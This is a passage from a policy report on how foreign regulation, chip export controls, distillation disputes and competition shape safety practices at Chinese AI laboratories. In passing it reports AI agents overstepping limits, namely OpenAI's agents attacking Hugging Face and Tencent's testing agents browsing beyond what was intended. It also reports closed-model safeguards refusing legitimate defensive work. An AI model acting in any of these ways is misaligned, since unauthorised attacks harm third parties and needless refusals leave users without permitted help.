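| Mainland China | $8.6 million (28.2%) | $45.7 million (39.2%) | 5.3 times |
| Rest of the world | $21.9 million (71.8%) | $70.8 million (60.8%) | 3.2 times |

MiniMax still earns most of its revenue abroad, though a smaller share than before. Its half-year accounts do not break down foreign revenue by country, so outsiders cannot calculate how much revenue it would lose if it were excluded from the EU. The AI Act's maximum fine for a company of this size is €15 million, roughly a quarter of what MiniMax earned abroad in those six months. That is a large sum for a company with 568 employees and a half-year loss of $358 million.

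Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million), five times that of a year earlier. Hosted access through its API and subscriptions brought in 86.5% of it, up from 15.2%. This makes Z.ai more like Firm A than it was in 2025, when it earned most of its revenue by installing models on Chinese customers' own machines. But the accounts don't break revenue down by region. The Standard's *China's Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*, a Reuters report on the 2025 results, described China as the company's primary market and Southeast Asia as the focus of its expansion. API revenue has since grown so fast that this description may no longer be accurate.

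Investors matter more than customers to Z.ai for now. In July 2026 it sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), which was more than 28 times its revenue for the previous half-year. Large shareholders could therefore have more influence than any single foreign buyer if they demanded published safety tests.

### Private companies that can set conditions

Private companies, as well as regulators, can make access conditional. They can refuse to host, buy or insure a model without proving that anyone broke a law.

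Cloud hosts have the most direct control over how businesses use open models. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud nine days after DeepSeek released it, and said it had first evaluated the model's safety and reviewed its security. Because Microsoft did this work itself, its customers got a safer service but DeepSeek did not need to change anything. A host could instead require the laboratory to supply test results before listing a model. If Firm B earned €30 million a year through such a host and thought the host was 90% likely to enforce the requirement, p × L would be €27 million and B would comply. A laboratory whose licence lets anyone run its model for free has much less to lose.

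A model repository such as Hugging Face could ask for a safety report with every upload by a large developer. Compliance would be easy to check, and the request would apply before the files spread. The laboratories could move to ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, but they would lose some of the foreign programmers who make open release worthwhile. The repository would also risk losing models that attract many of its users.

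Corporate buyers can write tests, incident reports and audit rights into their contracts. Some European buyers have a legal reason to do so, because their own products must comply with the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to push developers of general-purpose models towards EU standards, so that customers' products would comply by default. A buyer worried mainly about data going to China can more easily run the open weights on a European server.

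Buyers do not always ask who made a model before they use it. In August 2026 Z.ai put a new model on OpenRouter and OpenCode, a programming tool, under the name Ox-Alpha and without identifying itself. According to Z.ai, Ox-Alpha became the most-used model on both platforms within a week and processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Previews like this are often free, which would explain some of the demand, but many developers still sent work to a model without knowing who had made it or how the maker had tested it.

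An insurer that covers businesses against AI errors could charge more, or refuse cover, when a customer uses a model with no published tests. But insurers need past claims to set a price, and there are hardly any for the rare disasters that dangerous-capability tests are meant to prevent. The higher premium would also affect the laboratory only if it led the customer to switch to another model.

Stock exchanges influence companies through disclosure rules. Bradford says companies can signal high standards by listing on an exchange with strict reporting rules. Hong Kong requires listed companies to publish an annual report on environmental, social and governance matters, and its law penalises false statements that are likely to mislead investors. This makes the safety statements of Z.ai and MiniMax, which are listed there, somewhat more credible. But the exchange does not specify which dangerous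 capabilities a laboratory should test for, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are not listed.

### What has changed for foreign customers

Chinese executives more often describe foreign rules as slow and expensive to comply with than as a barrier. In *China's AI firms hit fragmented global rules as overseas expansion gathers pace*, Wu reports for Jiemian News that regulators have blocked few overseas projects outright. The delays come from new legal analysis and technical work in each market, where companies often have to redesign their data flows, computing supply and security arrangements. The executives, whom Wu does not name, want more help from Chinese institutions with cross-border legal disputes.

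Their complaint is good evidence against a simple Brussels effect, because companies that redesign a system for each country are splitting their products by market. The demands they describe also differ from Western safety norms. Regulators in parts of Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa often want data stored locally or a partnership with a domestic company, and neither demand requires a laboratory to test whether its model could help with a cyberattack.

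This channel would clearly succeed if a laboratory began testing for dangerous capabilities, or held back a model, because foreign customers or their governments required it. Among responses to foreign pressure, DeepSeek's promises to Italy's competition authority come closest, but they dealt only with false answers.

Z.ai is the closest example of a lab adopting safety practices to attract foreign customers. It told investors in August 2026 that it limits access to its models' most sensitive hacking abilities to verified security researchers and institutions, and that it has outside teams assess what a model can do in high-risk tasks before releasing its weights. It gave a commercial reason, writing that companies decide whether to use a model in production partly based on outside confirmation of its security disclosures. But it did not specifically mention foreign buyers, and it carried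 out its red-team tests with Chinese security teams. Beijing's concern about hacking tools may have influenced these practices as much as customers did.

The same announcement described a public list of the software flaws that Z.ai's models had found, tracking each from discovery to repair. By then Z.ai had counted 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 flaws of medium or high severity. This appears to be the list that Z.ai later took down. If the government was behind the removal, as Colville suspects, Chinese rules overrode a practice that Z.ai had just presented to investors as a reason for customers to trust it.

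## Chip controls, sanctions and access to American models

Chinese laboratories want American-designed chips, and many of their engineers want to use American models. The United States can penalise a chip company in California for supplying these laboratories in breach of US rules. American AI companies also decide for themselves whom they serve.

None of these restrictions began as AI safety policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it aimed to keep China from technology that would modernise its military. Washington could still encourage safety by relaxing such restrictions for laboratories that test their models well, but there is no public case of it doing so for a Chinese laboratory.

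### Chip licences

A company that exports a controlled chip needs a licence from BIS, which may review applications case by case or with a presumption of denial. The foreign direct product rules extend American controls to many chips made abroad. A chip from a factory in Taiwan, for example, can be covered because its production relies on American technology, software or equipment. BIS widened these rules in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

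Relief from chip controls has so far depended on trade and money. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. BIS then announced case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The conditions in the rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), concern American supply, security and testing of the chips. The Chinese importer must also screen its customers so that no blacklisted company gets access to the chips, even remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So BIS can make a Chinese company's conduct a condition of supply, but it has not asked how importers test their AI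 models.

Many laboratories no longer need to import chips because they can rent them abroad. Graylin and colleagues report that in July 2026 frontier training in China still relied largely on chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which laboratories used through offshore partners. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

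The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed course on 16 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which took effect three days later. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

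A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 because its figure is for chips more advanced than the H100.

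As written, the rule is difficult to avoid. BIS adds up computing power across linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips that an operator starts using for Chinese customers only after export. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that it covers middlemen who train models for Chinese firms. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the supplier must assume that it needs a licence. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences unless the recipient's headquarters are in the United States.

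The rule's legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to let it regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power. China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

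BIS will review licence applications for these data centres case by case, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said what factors it will consider. BIS has exempted computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users. It is therefore willing to distinguish between uses of the same chips, though the law firms' summaries mention no exemption for safety testing.

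The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule came closest to including a safety condition. BIS designed it to give advanced chips and models to those who accepted "safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. But the mitigations were mainly meant to protect chips and model weights from theft or diversion, and China was among the countries denied access, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains. BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. It also dropped the accompanying export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

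### The Entity List and Z.ai

The Entity List is BIS's trade blacklist. A company on it can still do business, but its suppliers need licences for the goods, software and technology that American export rules cover.

Signing a safety pledge did not keep Z.ai's group off the US Entity List. The company, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and on 16 January 2025 BIS added ten companies from its group to the list. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) says that they advance China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It gives no further evidence and mentions neither the Seoul commitments nor any fault in Zhipu's safety work. By default, BIS now refuses licences for them. Zhipu replied that it had always promoted AI with the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu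 AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*.

The pledge did not protect Zhipu from the BIS listing, but it also gave American officials little evidence of safety work to reward, because the company had not yet published the safety framework it had promised. The case therefore doesn't show what would happen to a company with a record of independently checked tests. Z.ai has since adopted stricter safety practices, but nothing public suggests that BIS has reconsidered the listing.

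A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, can add a company to the list by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The same January 2025 notice removed three Indian nuclear organisations to support energy cooperation with India. It kept Indian reactors on the list if they were not under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. This is a precedent for making a listing depend on outside inspection, though there is none yet for AI.

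In 2025 BIS expanded the restrictions on listed companies to cover any company at least half owned by them, then suspended the change that November under a trade truce with China. It has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026).

### Distillation and access to American models

American companies themselves set most of the limits on Chinese use of their models. Anthropic, for example, bans commercial access from China. American companies and officials say that Chinese laboratories evade such bans to distil the models.

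In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of tasks to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer does not need the teacher's weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a rival's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. More than 13 million came from MiniMax, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026). By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect such campaigns, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The White House made a similar accusation in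 a memo that month, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of having extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The companies allegedly sent requests by several routes and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

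China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In the published accounts, the ministry did not answer the allegation of unauthorised access. Outsiders can't easily check that allegation, because the account records belong to the American companies, which compete with the accused. Still, three rival companies and several government agencies have reported the same practice, so some campaigns very probably took place.

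Distillation is unlikely to explain most of what Chinese models can do. Even 100 billion tokens of stolen answers would be only 0.3% of the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. They could matter much more in the later stage of training, which needs far less data. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on coding, agentic reasoning and tool use, all skills that developers improve at that stage.

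Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, because training data made up of answers to programming tasks contains few refusals of dangerous requests. The developer could still train the distilled model separately to refuse them.

Limits on access can also hinder safety testing. DeepSeek's release policy depends on comparing its models with the leading closed ones. This involves sending the closed models dangerous requests, which an American company could easily mistake for an attack. If DeepSeek cannot test the strongest models, it will have to rely on published scores or compare its own model with weaker ones. No American company is known to have offered Chinese laboratories supervised access for this purpose.

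### Whether controls help or harm safety work

Amodei has argued since 2025 that chip controls give democracies a lead over China, and that democracies could use part of that lead to make AI safer before building more powerful systems. There is a lead, probably toward the upper end of four to nine months. Graylin thinks the controls have hurt Chinese laboratories, and that the laboratories have not fully got around them in developing their most advanced models. People he met in Shanghai put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the international leaders. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher whom Singh cites, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group trained their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the lead has lasted despite considerable gaps in the controls, and the November rule could widen the lead.

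But an American lead improves safety only if American laboratories spend the extra time on safety, which export controls don't require. The lead also does little to make Chinese models safer, and it could even reduce the conditions on their release, since DeepSeek's strictest rules apply only to models that match the leading closed ones.

Several of Graylin's contacts argued the opposite. They said laboratories short of computing power were more likely to cut corners on safety, and that Washington would let them have more chips if it really cared about safety. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but one can roughly check their claim by comparing the computing power needed for training with that needed for testing.

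The table uses 750 H100s, about the most that Chinese companies can rent in total from one data centre without triggering the new licence requirement. It assumes the chips run at 35% of their top speed in training and 5% when generating text. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six in training.

| Task | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model like DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 months |
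| Train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.4 × 10^24 | 14 months |
| Generate 10 billion tokens with V4-Pro in safety tests | 9.8 × 10^20 | 7 hours |
| Retrain V4-Pro on 10 billion tokens to see how dangerous it could become | 2.9 × 10^21 | 3 hours |

Ten billion tokens is enough text to fill tens of thousands of books. Real tests take longer than the table shows, because agents wait for software tools, and people must design the tasks and read the results. But a laboratory that can train V4-Pro can find the chips to test it. Testing is also easier to spread across small, unconnected data centres, whereas training needs thousands of chips working closely together. The November rule therefore restricts training far more than testing.

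Safety grades also suggest that a lack of chips does not explain weak safety practices. Mistral can buy American chips freely, yet it scored below all three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. Alibaba failed on risk assessment despite running one of China's largest cloud businesses. A company needs no chips to publish a test it has already run.

The contacts' argument is stronger if it is about staff time. Graylin found that engineers spend considerable time adapting models to Chinese chips. DeepSeek has only a small fraction of Anthropic's staff, so this work could easily take people away from testing. When chips are scarce, managers may also put training and paying customers ahead of testing, even if testing needs few chips.

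Controls probably do more damage to goodwill than to testing capacity. Graylin's contacts complained more about export controls and blacklists than about tariffs, and they doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* warned that the November rule might affect the two governments' first talks on AI safety.

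Controls and cooperation can also proceed separately. The Commerce Department already restricts Chinese laboratories through BIS while its testing institute, CAISI, evaluates their models. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and used outside testers despite its listing. Graylin cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to prevent naval accidents while remaining enemies. Keeping controls and cooperation separate works best where a company acts for its own reasons or outsiders can test a model without the company's help. It is harder where the Chinese side would have to hand over unpublished evidence, since it might reasonably expect something in return.

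### Trading relief for safety practice

Graylin suggests one such exchange, in which the United States would take a few non-sensitive companies off its lists as a reversible trial, with conditions attached. He also wants the two countries to agree on a common vocabulary for AI incidents and a set of tests that both recognise. Removal from the lists was the request he heard most often in Shanghai. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their designations, while Huawei had accepted its own as permanent. Sceptics object that the United States would give up real capability in return for goodwill. Graylin answers that an arrangement should count as a success if it improves on the present situation and gives the two sides something new to verify.

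A promise to test would be too easy to break, so relief would have to depend on evidence:

- Both sides would agree on the tests and pass marks before the laboratory finished the model.
- An evaluator acceptable to both would test the model before release. For open weights, that would include a version without server-side filters and an attempt to retrain it for dangerous tasks.
- The evaluator would record a digital fingerprint of the files it tested. Anyone could compare this with the published weights to check that the laboratory had not substituted another model.
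- Training logs and incident reports would show problems that a finished model might hide. China's Data Security Law could require Beijing's approval before they went to a foreign agency.

The nuclear safeguards in the Indian case and the inspection of Chinese audit papers in Hong Kong show that governments can accept outside checks on sensitive work. Under American chip policy, a 2024 scheme for trusted data centres could also require on-site reviews and assurances from the host government, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. The checks addressed chip theft and misuse, and BIS abolished the scheme in the November rule.

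Removal from the Entity List would be a poor reward for good testing. BIS listed Z.ai for helping China's military, and a laboratory could test its models thoroughly while still helping the military. All the departments on the committee would also have to agree to the removal. A licence to rent chips abroad would be a better reward, because the data centre's operator could cut off access within minutes if the laboratory broke the terms, whereas chips already in China are hard to recover. The operator could also limit the laboratory to small, unconnected groups of chips, which would be enough for most tests but of little use for training a frontier model.

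The laboratory would have to believe that the reward depended on its tests. American chip policy has recently changed with trade talks and payments to the US government, so a Chinese manager could reasonably expect a tariff dispute to end the laboratory's access, however well the tests went. BIS could give a firmer assurance by writing safety criteria into the November rule, on which it is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

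## How competition with American laboratories changes safety conduct

Competition with American laboratories can also change how Chinese ones behave. A laboratory that fears losing customers to a rival has a reason to release its models sooner and shorten its safety tests. But laboratories also copy the market leader, and if the leader restricts its most dangerous models, others may come to see caution as a mark of quality and want to show it too.

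In July 2026 Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's Mythos 5 as reportedly the best model for hacking tasks, and noted that Anthropic offered it to only a few companies. A developer that restricts a model this way loses sales but also advertises how powerful the model is.

Some of the pressure to hurry that month came from inside China. Days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 at a tenth of its standard price. Alibaba promised open weights "soon" and said the model trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5, but it had published no benchmark results. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba partly wanted to disrupt K3's momentum while Moonshot was winning paying customers and planning to go public.

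### A game between two laboratories

A simple game shows when each effect should be stronger. Suppose laboratories A and B each have a new model and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be cautious (finish the safety tests and fix any faults before release) or to rush. The points below are invented and represent everything a laboratory cares about, including income, reputation and the damage from an accident. A's points come first in each pair.

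| | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If q is the probability that B will be cautious, A can expect:

- from caution: 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q
- from rushing: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

If A thinks B will be cautious with probability q, caution is the better choice for A when 4q > 2 + q, which means q is above two thirds. At 50%, caution earns 2 points on average and rushing earns 2.5. At 80%, caution earns 3.2 and rushing earns 2.8. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each laboratory would choose caution if it were sure the other would too.

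If the payoff for rushing alone rises from 3 to 5, A should rush whatever it expects B to do. Rushing earns A 5 points instead of 4 if B is cautious, and 2 instead of 0 if B rushes. The same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both rush and get 2 points each, although they could have had 4 each if both had been cautious.

If T is the payoff for rushing alone, A should be cautious only when q > 2 / (6 − T). The required probability is 50% when T is 2 and 80% when T is 3.5. When T reaches 4, no probability is high enough.

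Visible restraint helps in the assurance game because it raises q. A laboratory that publishes its test results or openly delays a launch gives its rivals a reason to expect caution, so they can be cautious too with less risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that sees the same restraint learns only that it can safely earn 5 points by rushing. A penalty works better there. If a regulator took 2 points from any laboratory that rushed, rushing alone would earn 3 points and rushing together 0, so caution would never be the worse choice.

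Real laboratories differ from A and B in two ways. They release several models a year, so one that rushes now can expect its rivals to rush next time, and that expectation can keep laboratories cautious even in a prisoner's dilemma. There are also more than two of them. If a laboratory has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to be cautious, the chance that all five are cautious is only 59%. In the assurance game, that is too low to make caution the better choice if a single rushing rival can take the customers.

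### What decides which game the laboratories are in

How much a laboratory gains by rushing alone depends partly on how long an early release keeps its advantage, which in AI is often a short time. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world to ninth in about two months, and developers who use a service such as OpenRouter can switch models easily. Laboratories are therefore more likely to be in an assurance game, where each prefers caution if the others are cautious too, than they would be in an industry where the first company keeps its customers for years.

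How much caution hurts a laboratory's ability to compete depends on the form it takes. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his team had tried to use closed American models against the attack by OpenAI's agents. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue's company depends on open models, so he has an interest in telling this story, but it still shows how a safeguard that refuses legitimate requests can send a customer to a less restrictive rival.

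Liability also matters, because a developer that has to pay for the damage its model causes gains less by rushing than one whose victims bear the cost. For Chinese laboratories, the most important penalties come from Beijing, whose pressure varies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that China's leaders favour growth when they think the country is technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. If so, a laboratory would face the smallest penalty for rushing when China seemed to be losing the race. But this pattern does not reliably predict policy. DeepSeek's success in 2025 raised Beijing's confidence while the economy was weak, which Singer and Sheehan thought made the government's next moves unusually hard to predict.

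### The hacking restrictions of autumn 2026

The best recent case of Chinese restraint concerns hacking, where American companies restricted access first. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and written working attacks for them without human guidance.

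Some of the restrictions were voluntary, but the US government imposed others. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. A Chinese manager watching these events could have concluded that leading companies hold back dangerous models, or that governments intervene when companies do not.

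Three Chinese companies limited their own models that autumn.

| Model | Announced | Restriction | Evidence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Removed hacking material from training; weights promised by 4 November | Test scores with and without the cuts |
| Tencent's Hy4 | 4 November | Limited cybersecurity training to defensive uses | Summary of internal tests; full report promised with the weights |
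| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Reduced offensive ability; kept the weights private | Statement about stronger security measures |

Moonshot published the most detail. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily during the later stages of training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

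Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test that used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the original K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the new model's improvement. They also left its commercial appeal largely intact. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a coding benchmark and came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the terms of the game, Moonshot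 gave up little by being cautious, so the cuts do not show how it would behave if caution meant losing many customers.

Tencent trained Hy4 without material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems or testing them for weaknesses. Its security specialists found no sign that the model made break-ins easier, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent also tested the model and concluded that it could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. The claim about hacking is weaker evidence than Moonshot's comparison because it lacks scores or an outside check.

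Removing training data has limits even when a company does it well. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method balanced cost and effectiveness well, but that no method could eliminate the risk. A determined user could also train some of the missing skills back into a downloaded model.

### Imitation and its rivals as explanations

All three Chinese companies acted months after Anthropic, which is consistent with imitation. They also had more recent reasons to act. Beijing's draft ban on exporting AI tools for cyberattacks appeared only a week before Moonshot's announcement and 19 days before Tencent's, so it probably came too late to have prompted changes to training data. Other possible reasons date from July, when newspapers reported that Beijing was considering controls, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, and British and American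 testers criticised K3's safeguards.

The companies' choices also only partly match the draft. It would require a licence for AI that helps people find software flaws, yet all three companies kept or improved that ability, which they regard as defensive. A company worried only about the draft might have reduced both skills. Still, the draft could have affected how the companies presented their models, and it gave them a reason not to reverse the cuts.

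Commercial motives best explain why Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. Its Qwen3-Max was already closed in September 2025, long before the hacking restrictions. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that the company released three closed models in three days in April 2026, and links the policy to a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max* reports that Alibaba had announced in August that Qwen3.8-Max would be the first of its largest models with public weights. With Qwen4-Max, the company therefore returned to its usual practice after one planned exception.

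Commercial motives explain the cuts in hacking ability less well, because some customers pay for those skills. Moonshot might still have hoped to reassure investors before its listing or to ease pressure from Washington. The Decoder reported that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and having access to Nvidia chips covered by US export controls.

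The laboratories also had their own fears. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Hong Kong in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become strong enough to do real harm. Yao previously worked at OpenAI, so his views may have come partly from an American laboratory. Tencent had disclosed in October that AI agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. Outside researchers said agents linked to Tencent's cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service.

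American influence is clearest in Moonshot's release rule. The company wants to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly by saying that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. American releases therefore help set Moonshot's limit, as they do in DeepSeek's policy.

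This means American restraint can affect Moonshot even if Moonshot does not imitate it. If Anthropic keeps its strongest hacking model private, Moonshot presumably does not count that model as public, and Moonshot's limit stays lower. If American companies release stronger models to everyone, Moonshot can justify following three months later. Open rivals may also matter. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it.

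Imitation probably helped make limiting hacking ability a norm among respectable companies. Anthropic kept the ability in its model and restricted who could use it. Moonshot and Tencent instead weakened their models, which makes sense because they cannot vet everyone who downloads their weights. Z.ai is closer to Anthropic's approach, since it reserves its most sensitive hacking functions for verified researchers. The evidence does not show that any of the Chinese companies acted mainly because an American rival had done so first.

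### The changing American example

In early 2026, American companies set a weaker example of safety commitment for Chinese laboratories than they had a year before. In February, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and withdrew its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute found the same retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

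Making safety promises conditional on competitors' conduct makes sense in an assurance game, where a company should be cautious only if it expects its rivals to be. But conditional promises do little to reassure those rivals, because they give each company a reason to wait for the others. The calls for restraint in the first half of 2026 had this weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each call depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and their proposals did not define what would trigger or end a pause.

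The summer's accidents then led to some pauses. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg notes that this undercut the industry's usual argument that no company can escape the race. By then, both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a coordinated pace at the frontier.

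Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an account of its safety measures on 18 November and said it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

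Stopping training is better evidence of caution than a conditional promise, because rivals could use the delay to gain ground. But the reversal is only partial, since Anthropic and OpenAI acted on particular dangers without restoring a general promise to pause, and other American companies may not have agreed with them. Chinese laboratories also cannot check what OpenAI trains in private, or tell whether a delay also has technical causes.

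Chinese reactions were mixed. Xi Jinping said at the White House in September that AI development should always remain under human control, which Roytburg found close to what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. Yicai presented DeepSeek's policy and the American measures as part of one trend among leading companies, though DeepSeek published its policy three days after Amodei's proposal, too soon for it to have been a response. Yicai also doubted that companies would strictly enforce their own rules once safety conflicted with profit. In a headline on 25 November, it asked whether American claims about models too powerful to release were a warning or marketing.

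Some of China's partners suspect that calls for safety will protect the leading companies. Pakistan, a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg writes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the demands for testing and verification that Anthropic and OpenAI favour. A smaller laboratory that shares this suspicion may think American caution is meant to raise its costs, and see no reason to copy it.

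### The objection that rules at home hand China the lead

Many American critics argue that binding safety rules would slow Western laboratories while Chinese ones carried on. In game-theory terms, a Western law guarantees that one player will be cautious. This encourages the other player to be cautious too in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the cautious laboratory gets a payoff of 0 and its rival gets 5. The objection is therefore strongest if a Chinese laboratory could gain a large and lasting advantage from rules that applied only to its competitors.

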